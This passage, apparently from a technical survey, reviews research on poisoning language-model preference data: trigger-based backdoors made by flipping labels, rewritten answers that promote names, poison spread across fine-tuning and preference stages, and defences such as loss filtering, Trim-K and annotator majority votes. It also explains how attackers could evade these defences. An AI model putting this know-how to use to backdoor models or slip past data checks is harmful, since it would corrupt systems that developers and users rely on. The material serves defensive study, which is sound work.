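A reward model trained on clean HH-RLHF data scored the rewritten answer above the original winner 22% of the time, which rose to 88% after poisoning. On SHP, the share rose from 65% to 90%. Accuracy on clean pairs stayed at 72% to 73% on both datasets, so again it did not reveal the poisoning.

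The team then trained the language model by best-of-N sampling, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring answer. After three rounds on HH-RLHF, more than 99% of the answers to test prompts mentioned the name favourably, for each of six names. Criticism was harder to plant, with the share of answers that criticised the name ranging from below 1% to 75%, depending on the name.

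Baumgärtner and colleagues call detection ineffective against this attack, but they did not run a detector. They measured how closely each rewritten answer resembled the original winner in wording and embedding, and found a close resemblance, as expected given that they had asked the second model to imitate the original. A defender needs to separate two large groups of answers, not tell each rewritten answer from the one it imitates, and a small but consistent difference between the groups can be enough for that.

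Some of their other measurements suggest that such differences exist. The KL divergence between the word distributions of original winners and losers was 0.15 on HH-RLHF and 0.11 on SHP. Between original winners and rewritten answers, it was 0.27 and 0.32, respectively. The rewritten answer was longer than the original winner in 77% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, but in only 57% on SHP. In PoisonBench, answers rewritten to mention a car brand were also longer, averaging 68 words compared with 50 for the originals.

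The injected pairs also repeat prompts, because Baumgärtner and colleagues took each prompt from an existing pair that they left in the dataset. By their count, every HH-RLHF pair has a unique prompt, so a defender who listed repeated prompts would have found all 2,000 injected pairs together with the originals. This check would not work on SHP, where the average prompt has about nine pairs, and an attacker could avoid it by writing new prompts.

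Counting how often names appear might reveal the poisoning in both datasets. In the clean HH-RLHF data, according to Fu and colleagues, the car brand appears 56 times among the winners and 53 times among the losers. Poisoning 3% of the pairs adds it to about 4,800 more winners and no more losers. The wrong-tone pairs in *Best-of-Venom* would reduce that imbalance but make the name even more frequent. Neither team tried this defence. It would be less useful for a subject that people often discuss anyway, and useless against an attacker who promotes a style rather than a name.

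### Backdoors made from flipped labels

Pathmanathan and colleagues found a way to plant a backdoor with very few pairs. They trained a model on clean data with DPO, ranked the pairs by margin, then added the trigger to the pairs with the largest margins and flipped their labels. To measure the damage, they had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of answers to 200 triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

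For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, flipping 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) selected by the attacker gave an average rating of 3.42. Flipping a random 0.5% gave 2.26, and the attacker had to flip 4% at random to reach 3.43. A second measure, based on a clean reward model, showed a similar though slightly smaller advantage for selected pairs. The best pairs to flip depend on the model. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, but Llama 2 shared almost none of its top pairs with either, so the attacker needs access to a similar model.

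Making the model generally harmful without a trigger was much harder, and the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels even when choosing which pairs to flip. Wu and colleagues needed far fewer flips without a trigger, but they were moving one target up or down the ranking rather than changing the model's behaviour on every topic.

Pathmanathan and colleagues then tried four ways of finding the backdoored pairs, at a poisoning rate of 5%:

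| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, computed from last-layer embeddings | Poisoned and clean pairs did not separate |
| Clustering the pairs by their last-layer gradients and dropping small clusters | The clusters consisting mostly of poison held only one to five pairs each |
| Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss | Missed most of the poison, however the attacker had chosen the pairs |
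| Removing the pairs with the lowest loss | Found about 60% of the poison when the attacker had chosen pairs by margin, but little of it when the attacker had chosen them at random or by gradient |

The second defence comes from work on image classifiers, where the gradients of effective poisoned examples formed small, isolated clusters early in training. In the language model, the poisoned pairs were spread across the large clusters.

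The low-loss result contradicts the loss-outlier defence's assumption, but the trigger can explain it. Flipping a pair with a large margin normally produces a high loss, but the trigger lets the model learn to prefer the harmful answer when the trigger is present and the harmless one otherwise. Once the model has learned this exception, the pairs that had the largest margins may have large margins in the reversed order, and so a very low loss. Du and colleagues saw the start of this process in images of digits.

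Finding 60% of the poisoned pairs is a good result for such a simple method, but many would remain. At a 5% poisoning rate, about 850 of the dataset's 2,130 poisoned pairs would be missed. If the defender removes 10% of the data, as in the high-loss test, those pairs make up 2.2% of the remaining data. That is more than four times the rate at which attacker-selected pairs were already effective, although the missed pairs may be the weaker ones. An attacker who expects this defence can also select pairs at random and accept a higher poisoning rate.

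The failure of spectral signatures is more surprising, because Tran and colleagues designed them for backdoors. The trigger plays a different role here, however. In an image, the trigger is by itself a clue to the label. In a preference pair, it is part of the prompt, so it accompanies both the winner and the loser. If a model's features were simply a sum of one part for the prompt and one part for the answer,

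ψ(x, y) = a(x) + b(y)

then the trigger would cancel out of the difference vector, and the backdoored pair would look exactly like a flipped pair without a trigger. To learn the backdoor, the model needs features that combine the two, such as "a harmful answer after this phrase". Such features may account for only a small part of the variation between pairs, which would hide them from the spectral method. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that the groups did not separate, but they did not test this explanation.

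### Searching for the trigger itself

None of those four defences checks the prompts for repeated text. Yet 212 prompts contain the same trigger when 0.5% of the data is poisoned, and more than 2,000 do at 5%. Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that a defender can easily find artificial trigger words, which is one reason they avoided triggers.

Attackers can choose a less conspicuous trigger, but this often weakens the attack. Fu and colleagues compared eight triggers in the scenario that promotes the car brand. With an ordinary short question as the trigger, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that mentioned the brand rose by 6 percentage points. Three words or phrases unrelated to the conversation raised it by 85 to 97 points. There were exceptions, as one everyday word raised it by 57 points and an emoticon by only 5.

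A defender who finds the trigger may still not know everything that activates the backdoor. In one scenario, Fu and colleagues used a short question as the trigger to make answers less helpful, and then tested six paraphrases of it. The exact trigger lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score by 48 points, and the paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19. In another experiment, every prompt stated a year, and the poisoned pairs used two different years, both later than any in the clean pairs. The trained models also became less helpful when the prompt stated an even later year absent from training.

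The trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), prompts related to AI made the model express an unrequested negative view of AI. The attacker poisoned 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs and trained with DPO. The models learned to assign the attacker's answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but the answers they generated only partly reflected this preference. A search for a repeated phrase would not detect this poisoning, although an unusually large number of pairs about one topic might still be noticeable.

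A defender who discovers the backdoor only after training may still be able to remove it. Fu and colleagues tried this on models that mentioned the promoted names far too often. In 8,552 answers by Llama 3 8B, further training on triggered prompts with normal answers reduced mentions of one politician's name from 7,397 to 18, compared with 36 for a clean model. Training the model to avoid the poisoned answers reduced the count to zero, which removed even the normal mentions. Both methods depend on successful detection, because the first requires knowing the trigger and the second requires having the poisoned pairs.

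### How damage grows with the poisoning rate

A detector that misses some poisoned pairs can still be useful if the remaining ones do little harm. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For Llama 3 8B and the car brand, it is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where log is the natural logarithm, f is the share of answers that mention the brand when the trigger is present, and r is the poisoning rate as a fraction. The fit explains 97% of the variation in log f. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the number of mentions by about 4.2.

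| Poisoning rate | Answers mentioning the brand, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

For this example, the formula implies that small amounts of poison do almost nothing and that the damage then rises steeply as the amount grows. This is nearly the opposite of Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount can change a model's behaviour substantially. The steep rise helps the defender, because removing half the poison at a rate of 3% would cut the number of mentions by almost nine tenths.

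The formula cannot hold everywhere, since a share can't exceed 100%. For the politician's name and the same model, it predicts 189% at a poisoning rate of 3%, but the measured increase was 86 percentage points. The fit was correspondingly worse. When an attack is already this close to its maximum, halving the poison may weaken it much less.

The effect of a given poisoning rate also varies widely between models. At 3%, the increase in mentions, averaged over the four names, ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 points for Qwen1.5 14B. Training the Yi model for up to five passes instead of one still left the increase below 10 points. Nobody has explained this resistance, so developers can't yet reproduce it on purpose. There is also no general theoretical threshold below which poison is harmless, although *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*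 (Nika et al., 2025) derives bounds on the number of pairs an attacker needs to enforce a chosen policy.

### A filter that removed most of the damage

Superfilter, a tool for selecting training data, achieved the best result of any filter in PoisonBench. Fu and colleagues used it to score the preference data for instruction following, then trained on the top 10%. They tested it on the four scenarios with a trigger and flipped labels. The table shows by how many points the trigger lowered each quality of the answers, as scored by a separate reward model.

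| Quality under attack | Llama 3 8B, all data | Llama 3 8B, filtered | Qwen1.5 14B, all data | Qwen1.5 14B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 48.0 | 8.4 | 50.2 | 6.4 |
| Truthfulness | 14.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Honesty | 6.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Instruction following | 46.9 | 6.1 | 45.7 | 7.6 |

The filter worked on both models and in all four scenarios, removing more than 80% of the damage to helpfulness and instruction following. It did so even though Fu and colleagues had tried to make the false labels look plausible by flipping pairs whose two answers were similar in overall quality but differed in the attribute under attack.

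The reason the filter worked is less clear. It may have detected the poisoned pairs because their recorded winners were worse on the quality under attack and because the added question made the prompt fit the answer less well. But it also cut the training set from about 62,000 pairs to 6,200. With one pass through the data, the model took a tenth as many training steps, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that their backdoors grew stronger with longer training. A random selection of the same size would also have contained about 310 poisoned pairs instead of 3,100, which might have weakened the backdoor too. Fu and colleagues don't report a run on a random tenth of the data, which would show how much the filter's scores contributed.

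The models trained on the filtered data scored within 0.05 points of a clean model when the trigger was absent. This suggests that discarding nine tenths of the data did little to lower scores, but such a close match is surprising with so much less training data, unless the clean model's data went through the same filter.

Fu and colleagues did not test Superfilter on the rewritten answers, but it would probably do worse on them. A reward model gave those answers average scores of 57 to 61, close to the original winners' 59 to 61 and well above the losers' 55 to 56. A filter that looks for poor answers has little to detect when the attacker uses a capable language model to write good ones.

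Screening the finished model's output with Llama Guard, a model that flags unsafe answers, left the damage almost unchanged in most cases. This makes sense because an answer can be unhelpful or dishonest without being unsafe.

### A loss that stops pulling

Fu and colleagues also compared five training objectives on HH-RLHF, using Llama 2 7B and a trigger-and-flip attack on helpfulness and harmlessness. The trigger lowered scores by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 28.6 under rDPO, which corrects for random label noise. Two other objectives had drops of 27.6 and 28.4 points, and identity preference optimization (IPO) had the smallest drop, 22.7 points.

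The IPO loss of a pair is

loss = ( log(π(W|x) / π₀(W|x)) − log(π(L|x) / π₀(L|x)) − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ is a setting that determines the target 1/(2τ). The difference between the logarithms is the DPO margin without the factor β. The DPO loss keeps falling as this difference grows, so training never quite stops pulling the two answers apart. The IPO loss reaches zero when the difference equals the target, and any further growth increases it. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO resists the attack partly because it overfits less.

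However, the backdoor also had more effect on prompts without the trigger. On those prompts, the IPO-trained model's helpfulness differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO. The published score doesn't show whether helpfulness rose or fell. If it fell, as seems likely, IPO weakened the backdoor partly by spreading the damage to ordinary prompts, which would at least make the attack easier to notice.

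### Selecting pairs by what the reward model represents

Shi and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a method that can also choose which pairs to remove. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as refusing a harmful request. To find the ones related to safety, they looked for features that differed in strength between winning and losing responses, and had GPT-4o rate their relevance. They kept 32 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features.

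Let Φ(y) be the total strength of the safe features in answer y minus that of the unsafe ones. Each pair then gets the score

Φ(W) / length of W − Φ(L) / length of L

A high score means the safer answer was preferred. Shi and colleagues clean a dataset by removing the pairs with the lowest scores, which improved the reward model's results on a safety benchmark.

The cleaning and the poisoning were separate experiments, so the improvement is not evidence that the filter can stop an attack. The formula gives some reason to think it could, though. Flipping a label swaps W and L, which reverses the sign of the score. Shi and colleagues chose to flip the pairs with the highest scores. After the flip, those pairs would have the lowest scores, so the filter would remove them first. Spectral signatures would not single out flipped pairs in this way, because they square the score, which removes its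 sign.

The defender would need features from a reward model that the false labels hadn't distorted too much, and would also need to know the attacker's goal. Safety features, for example, are little help in detecting a pair that promotes a brand. An honest preference can also produce a low score or a high loss.

### Keeping the training stages apart

Developers often fine-tune the language model on the winning answers in a preference dataset and then train the reward model on the pairs, so an attacker who corrupts that dataset affects both stages. In *Best-of-Venom*, the rewritten answers made up 2.3% of the fine-tuning examples on HH-RLHF and 5.1% on SHP.

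An attack on best-of-N sampling needs both kinds of poison, because the reward model can only favour answers that the language model writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model mentioned the name in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, at least one of 32 independent answers would do so for 83% of prompts. At a rate of 1%, this falls to 28%. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model also preferred the rewritten answers to the original winners at least 83% of the time.

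One experiment estimated the effect of separating the data by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language models' answers. After fine-tuning and after the first round of best-of-N sampling, the reward model selected few answers containing the name, even though the language model had written some. It selected them regularly only once most of the answers contained the name.

This was a simulation, and no language model was trained on the clean reward model's choices. It may understate the benefit, because in a pipeline with truly separate data, each round would have trained on mostly clean answers and the name might never have become so common. However, even the clean SHP reward model preferred the rewritten answers to the original winners 65% of the time, so a clean reward model is not necessarily neutral.

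In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the complete sequence with Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. They poisoned the fine-tuning data, the preference data or both, and compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used in RLHF.

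Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples in which the model refuses a request made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Then training the model on clean preference data, with either DPO or PPO, reduced the success rate to almost zero. A developer who tested the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

It was inactive, however, and poisoned preference data could bring it back. The two algorithms behaved differently:

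- **With DPO**, the two sources of poison added up. For the smallest model, poisoning the preference data alone gave full success only at a rate of 2%. With about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples, 1% or less was enough.
- **With PPO**, neither source achieved much alone. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had no meaningful effect, but the same pairs activated the backdoor when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples.

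The explanation for best-of-N sampling also fits this difference. PPO rewards only answers that the model writes, so a poisoned reward model cannot reinforce compliance with harmful requests if the model never complies. DPO directly raises the probability of the answer labelled as preferred, whether or not the model would have written it.

Keeping the data for different stages separate therefore protects PPO better than DPO. An attacker who can reach only one source gains little against PPO at the tested rates, but one who poisons enough preference pairs succeeds against DPO without poisoning the fine-tuning data. Separation also fails if the attacker can reach both sources.

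Combining the two sources can even make the attack easier. Sanderson and colleagues compared poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs with poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples. The combined attack reached a high success rate sooner. It also used fewer poisoned records, roughly 450 instead of 640, because there are far fewer refusal examples than preference pairs.

Approving each dataset separately is therefore risky. A preference dataset with 1% of its pairs poisoned may look harmless when a developer tests it on a clean model, but it can activate a backdoor in a model that somebody else has fine-tuned.

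### Rewards that need no preference labels

Some reinforcement learning uses no preference pairs. Instead, a program can check the model's work by comparing its final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or by running tests on its code. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training algorithm for such tasks. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the program scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

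GRPO compares answers using scores that a program calculates during training. No annotator has recorded which answer is better, so an attacker has no labels to flip and no set of preference pairs to add to. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments for this kind of reason, describing it as robust to preference poisoning in their setting.

The protection comes from the automatic check, not from GRPO itself. If a developer uses GRPO with a reward model trained on human preferences, false labels can distort the scores as they do with PPO. An attacker could still tamper with the reference solutions or tests that automatic checks use, but the defender can verify those in a way that is impossible for a preference.

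## Trimming the pairs whose flips would matter most

Flipping a label reverses a pair's difference vector but leaves its length unchanged. Spectral signatures fail on preference data partly for this reason, but Yang and colleagues used the same property to design a defence for DPO, called Trim-K. It works as follows:

1. Compute the flip impact β‖v‖ of every pair from the features of its two outputs.
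2. Choose a number K that is at least as large as the number of labels the attacker may have flipped.
3. Remove the K pairs with the highest flip impact.
4. Train with plain DPO on the remaining pairs.

An attacker can't change this ranking by flipping labels, and the defender doesn't need any clean data. But the method ignores whether a label looks plausible. The warm and blunt answers about the presentation differ a lot, so Trim-K might remove that pair even if its label is correct. It would keep a falsely labelled pair whose two answers are nearly the same, because that label can do little harm.

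### Why the method does not look for false labels

There is a limit to how well anyone can identify a flipped label when each pair has only one. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated it for a defender who knows the true margin z of every pair and considers a flipped label as likely as a true one. Even the best possible test then gives the wrong answer with probability

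1 / (1 + exp(|z|))

This is 12% at a margin of 2 and 1.8% at a margin of 4. To find every flip in a dataset of n pairs, the defender needs margins of about log n, which is about 12 for 160,000 pairs.

Rare flips are even harder to identify. If an attacker has flipped 0.3% of the labels, then by Bayes' rule a label that contradicts the true order is more likely to be an honest choice than a flip unless the margin exceeds 5.8. Trim-K avoids this problem by limiting the harm from undetected flips.

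### The guarantee

Let F be the average DPO loss on the clean dataset of N pairs. Let F̃ be the loss that the defender minimises, averaged over the N − K remaining pairs with whatever false labels they contain. For any choice of at most K flips, Yang and colleagues prove that

‖∇F̃ − ∇F‖ ≤ B + Kδ/(N − K)

where B is the bias from discarding clean data and δ is the largest flip impact among the remaining pairs. The last term follows from the fixed gradient shift. Flips among the removed pairs have no effect. In the worst case, all K flips are among the remaining pairs, where each shifts the gradient by at most δ.

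The guarantee has three main conditions: the policy must be log-linear, K must be at least the true number of flips, and training must stay within a bounded region around the reference policy. The last condition is necessary because the logistic loss flattens as margins grow, and on a flat loss a small constant error in the gradient can move the parameters further with every step. Within the region, the loss has a curvature of at least μ, so the parameters end up no further from the clean result than the gradient error divided by μ, however long training lasts.

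However, the guarantee does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Let S be the summed flip impact of the K removed pairs. With plain DPO, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N. For Trim-K, the defender can't compute B exactly without the clean labels, and the limit Yang and colleagues derive from the impact scores is (Kδ + S)/N. This is larger than S/N even before adding the term for the remaining flips. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

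The true bias may be much smaller than this limit. But even if it were zero, trimming 30% of the data would improve the worst case only if the removed pairs had, on average, more than 1.43 times the flip impact δ.

The guarantee becomes even looser when it is converted into a limit on policy distance, because the policy distance can be as large as half the squared distance between the parameters. In one experiment, the parameter distance was 8.25, which allows a policy distance of up to 34, but the measured policy distance was 0.018.

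### Softer trimming and a penalty

Trim-K discards many correctly labelled pairs, so Yang and colleagues also tried reducing their weight instead. If r is a pair's rank by flip impact, with 1 the highest, each of the top K pairs gets the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

and all the others keep a weight of 1. A small τ gives nearly the same result as removing the pairs, and a large one nearly the same as plain DPO. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the top pair had a weight of 0.09, a pair halfway down the trimmed range had 0.30, and a pair just inside the cut-off had almost 1.

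Both versions can be combined with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

(λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ stands for the reference policy's parameters. The penalty raises the curvature from μ to μ + λ, so a given gradient error moves the parameters less far, but it also adds an error of its own.

### Results with 30% of the labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested these methods in the same Reddit experiment where rDPO and Dr. DPO increased the damage from targeted flips. The table shows how far the resulting policies were from one trained with plain DPO on clean labels.

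| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best against highest-impact flips, reducing the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favourable case possible, because the attacker and the defender used the same ranking and the same K, so trimming removed exactly the flipped pairs. The remaining 0.018 comes from training without those pairs, and Trim-K had the same distance when the labels were clean and K was still 30% of the data. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose different pairs.

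Random flips are spread evenly over the ranking, so trimming 30% of the data removes about 30% of them and leaves the poisoning rate the same. The small improvement over plain DPO is within the variation between runs.

Trimming alone made the damage from targeted flips worse. The attacker chooses pairs mainly by the direction of their difference vectors, not their length, and Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Even this figure overstates how well the ranking found them, because about 22% of all pairs had a flip impact of zero and the attacker had no reason to flip those. Removing 48,000 of the other pairs at random would have caught 38% of the flips.

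The zeros probably arise because Yang and colleagues embedded each prompt and answer together and cut the text off after 256 tokens, so two answers to a long prompt could have identical features. Flip impact measures how much a label affects the model given the features it uses, which can differ from how much the choice matters to people.

After trimming, 27,768 flips remained among 112,000 pairs, so the poisoning rate had fallen from 30% to 25%. Yang and colleagues point out that trimming also removed correctly labelled pairs with a high impact. Pairs with long difference vectors contribute most to the curvature of the loss, so removing them flattens it and allows the remaining flips to move the parameters further. This may explain why the harm from removing correctly labelled pairs outweighed the benefit of a lower poisoning rate. The penalty restores some curvature, which would explain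 why trimming helped only when combined with the penalty.

Trim-K with the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, and the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so the penalty accounts for about 93% of their combined improvement over plain DPO. WDPO and KLDPO did slightly better than both.

The small additional benefit seems to come from the impact scores. Yang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the same number of pairs at random from those with a nonzero flip impact. Under targeted flips, random removal gave a distance 0.009 higher than Trim-K did, and Trim-K did better in all ten trials. On clean data, random removal was better by about the same amount.

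These defences can reduce performance when there is no attack. With clean labels and K at 30%, soft trimming lowered performance by 0.007, less than half as much as Trim-K. The penalty alone lowered it by 0.069, more than flipping a random 30% of the labels did with no defence. A defender would have to know the type of attack to choose well, since trimming without the penalty is the best of these methods against highest-impact flips and the worst against targeted ones.

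### Smaller attacks and other datasets

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, at poisoning rates from 5% to 30%. They measured the policy distance over two answers per prompt instead of 100, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Plain DPO | Penalty alone | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
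|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At 5%, the methods with a penalty were at least twice as far from the clean policy as plain DPO. At 10%, Trim-K with the penalty was about level with plain DPO on Stanford Human Preferences and still worse on the other two datasets. At 20% and above, it beat plain DPO on all three. Trimming without the penalty never clearly beat plain DPO. So the defence begins to help between 10% and 20%, far above the rates at which other attacks on preference data have succeeded.

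The low-rate attacks in this test were weak, though. The attacker wanted to reverse everything the model had learned in training, but flipping 5% of the labels could produce only about a third of the gradient shift needed. An attacker with a narrower goal could do more with the same number of flips.

Wu and colleagues needed only about 90 flips among 30,000 pairs to promote one answer. If those flips have no more impact than other pairs, removing the 90 highest-impact pairs would catch fewer than one of them on average. The guarantee would still hold, with a term of only 0.003δ for the remaining flips. But the guarantee limits the error in the gradient averaged over the whole dataset, and a small average error can still move one answer up the ranking. Yang and colleagues did not test Trim-K against this kind of attack.

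They tested what happens when the defender guesses K wrongly. With the true poisoning rate fixed at 20%, they varied K from 0% to 32% of the pairs and chose the best value by comparing the results with a clean policy, which a real defender wouldn't have. Without the penalty, not trimming at all (K = 0) was best in 16 of 18 runs across both forms of trimming. With the penalty, the best K was usually 32%, but the gain over the penalty alone was small. On HH-RLHF, for example, the distance fell from 0.0636 with the penalty alone to 0.0628 with K at 32%.

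### A small nonlinear policy

The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, where the shift from a flipped label changes during training. Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test with a 272-parameter network on top of frozen text embeddings. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the policy distance was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K alone, 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty.

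Recomputing the impact scores every 500 steps reduced the last figure to 0.106. The share of flipped pairs in the trimmed set barely changed, from 41% to 42%. The pattern matches the linear experiments, and the benefit of adding trimming to the penalty was larger, at 18.7% compared with 9.3%. But a model with 272 parameters is far smaller than a language model, where recomputing the scores would also require a gradient for both answers in every pair.

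Yang and colleagues used the geometry of preference pairs to obtain a limit on the damage that holds whichever pairs the attacker flips. None of the four defences that Wu and colleagues borrowed from classification had such a limit that both covered a large group of flips and was tight enough to be useful. In practice, however, Trim-K helps only a little, and most of the protection against targeted flips comes from an ordinary penalty that is not specific to preferences.

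### Other defences against deliberate corruption

A different guarantee applies to full neural networks and covers injected pairs as well as flips. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split HH-RLHF into 20 parts and used DPO to train a separate model on each. The models vote on every token of an answer. A poisoned pair can affect only the model trained on its part of the data, so k poisoned pairs can change at most k votes. If the winning token leads the runner-up by more than 2k votes, an attacker who poisons k pairs cannot change the result.

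With 20 voters, this guarantee can cover at most nine pairs in a dataset of about 161,000. At that limit, it protected the first token of the answer for 10–46% of test prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the leading tokens raised the range to 42–62%.

The method did much better in practice than the guarantee requires. Ghitu and Wicker used the attack from PoisonBench to poison 10% of the pairs. In the most successful attack, on a 1-billion-parameter model, voting reduced the success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. The guarantee can't explain this, because roughly a tenth of the pairs in every part were poisoned. Each part's model trained on only about 8,000 pairs, so it may have learned the backdoor less well. The comparison was with a single model trained on all the data, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from voting.

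This method extends Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence for classifiers. It also applies to preference data because it doesn't depend on what poisoned examples look like. Its main drawback is that the developer has to run 20 models to produce each answer.

Luo and colleagues instead tried to correct individual labels. Their method starts from a plain DPO model and gives each pair a weight from 0, which reverses the label, to 1, which trusts it fully. The weight falls when the model strongly contradicts the label. In their language-model experiment, the win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

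The theory allows the attacker to choose any pairs to flip, but it requires the initial model to point in roughly the right direction, which a targeted attack is designed to prevent. If most labels in a group are false, the method could reverse the honest ones.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) discourages the model from becoming too confident in any label. It adds ρ · max(z, 0) to the DPO loss, where z is the margin, so the loss is smallest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 at ρ = 0.05, instead of letting the margin grow without limit. To test this, Jian and Yang flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest margins and trained a 1-billion-parameter model. Their method beat rDPO and Dr. DPO at the higher poisoning rates, but Dr. DPO did well at the lower ones, and every method got worse as the rate rose. They measured accuracy on clean test pairs, which can miss damage to a single target.

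Theoretical work suggests that more data alone won't solve the problem. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) studied a learner that collects comparisons as it trains and weights them by how uncertain its reward estimates are. They proved an upper bound on the learner's total loss in which the part due to an attack grows in proportion to the number of flipped labels. If the attacker flips a constant share of the labels, the average of this part per comparison doesn't shrink as the learner collects more data.

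When a policy is learned from a fixed dataset, how tightly its error can be bounded depends on how well the data cover the behaviours it might choose. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), the best guarantees allow an error proportional to the corrupted share ε, but earlier work that assumed weaker coverage achieved only an error proportional to √ε. At a poisoning rate of 1%, √ε is ten times as large as ε.

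## Screening annotators instead of pairs

The defences described so far ignore who supplied each label. A single reversed pair can look like unusual taste, but the annotator may have labelled hundreds of other pairs, and a long record of odd choices is harder to explain that way.

If honest annotators disagree with the majority on 20% of pairs, someone who labels 400 pairs will disagree on about 80, with a standard deviation of 8. An attacker who always records the opposite of an honest choice would disagree on about 320, far more than any honest annotator would by chance. But an attacker who flips only 20 of the 400 labels raises the expected count from 80 to 92. About one in fifteen honest annotators would exceed 92 by chance, and more would in practice because some people have less common tastes. Five such attackers could flip 100 labels between them, which is more than the roughly 90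 needed for the attack on the language model.

### How much of the data one person controls

Wu and colleagues point out that the dataset behind that experiment contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. If everyone did the same amount of work, each annotator would have labelled 1.4% of the data, or about 430 of the 30,000 pairs in the experiment.

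This comparison favours the attacker, though, because the attacker in the experiment picked the 90 most useful flips from the whole dataset. If the developer assigned pairs at random, one annotator would see one or two of those 90 pairs, and four annotators together would see about five. The next-best flips may be nearly as useful in such a repetitive dataset, but Wu and colleagues did not run the attack with flips restricted to a few annotators' pairs.

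They propose having more annotators label fewer pairs each and taking a majority vote over several labels per pair, but they tested neither precaution. Recruiting more annotators makes bribery more expensive but protects less against an attacker who can register under many names.

### What a majority vote can and can't do

Suppose 5% of annotators are dishonest, the developer assigns them at random, and five people label each pair. If the honest annotators all agree, the attackers need three of the five labels to reverse the result. The chance of that is

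10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

With five labels per pair, malicious annotators would reverse about 35 pairs in a dataset of 30,000, compared with about 220 with three labels and 1,500 with one. Five labels cost five times as much as one, but they protect the dataset far better than any of the filters did.

Majority voting protects the data only if pairs are assigned to annotators at random. If annotators can choose which pairs to label, three people who agree to target the same 90 pairs can reverse all of them with 270 labels, or 0.18% of the total. Attackers who supply 5% of all labels could reverse 2,500 pairs, more than the 1,500 they would control without the vote.

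Majority voting also protects least when honest annotators disagree. If 5% of annotators are dishonest and each pair gets five labels, about 23% of pairs get at least one dishonest label. The table shows the effect of one such label.

| Honest annotators who prefer answer A | A wins with five honest labels | A wins with four honest labels and one dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 75% | 90% | 74% |
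| 60% | 68% | 48% |

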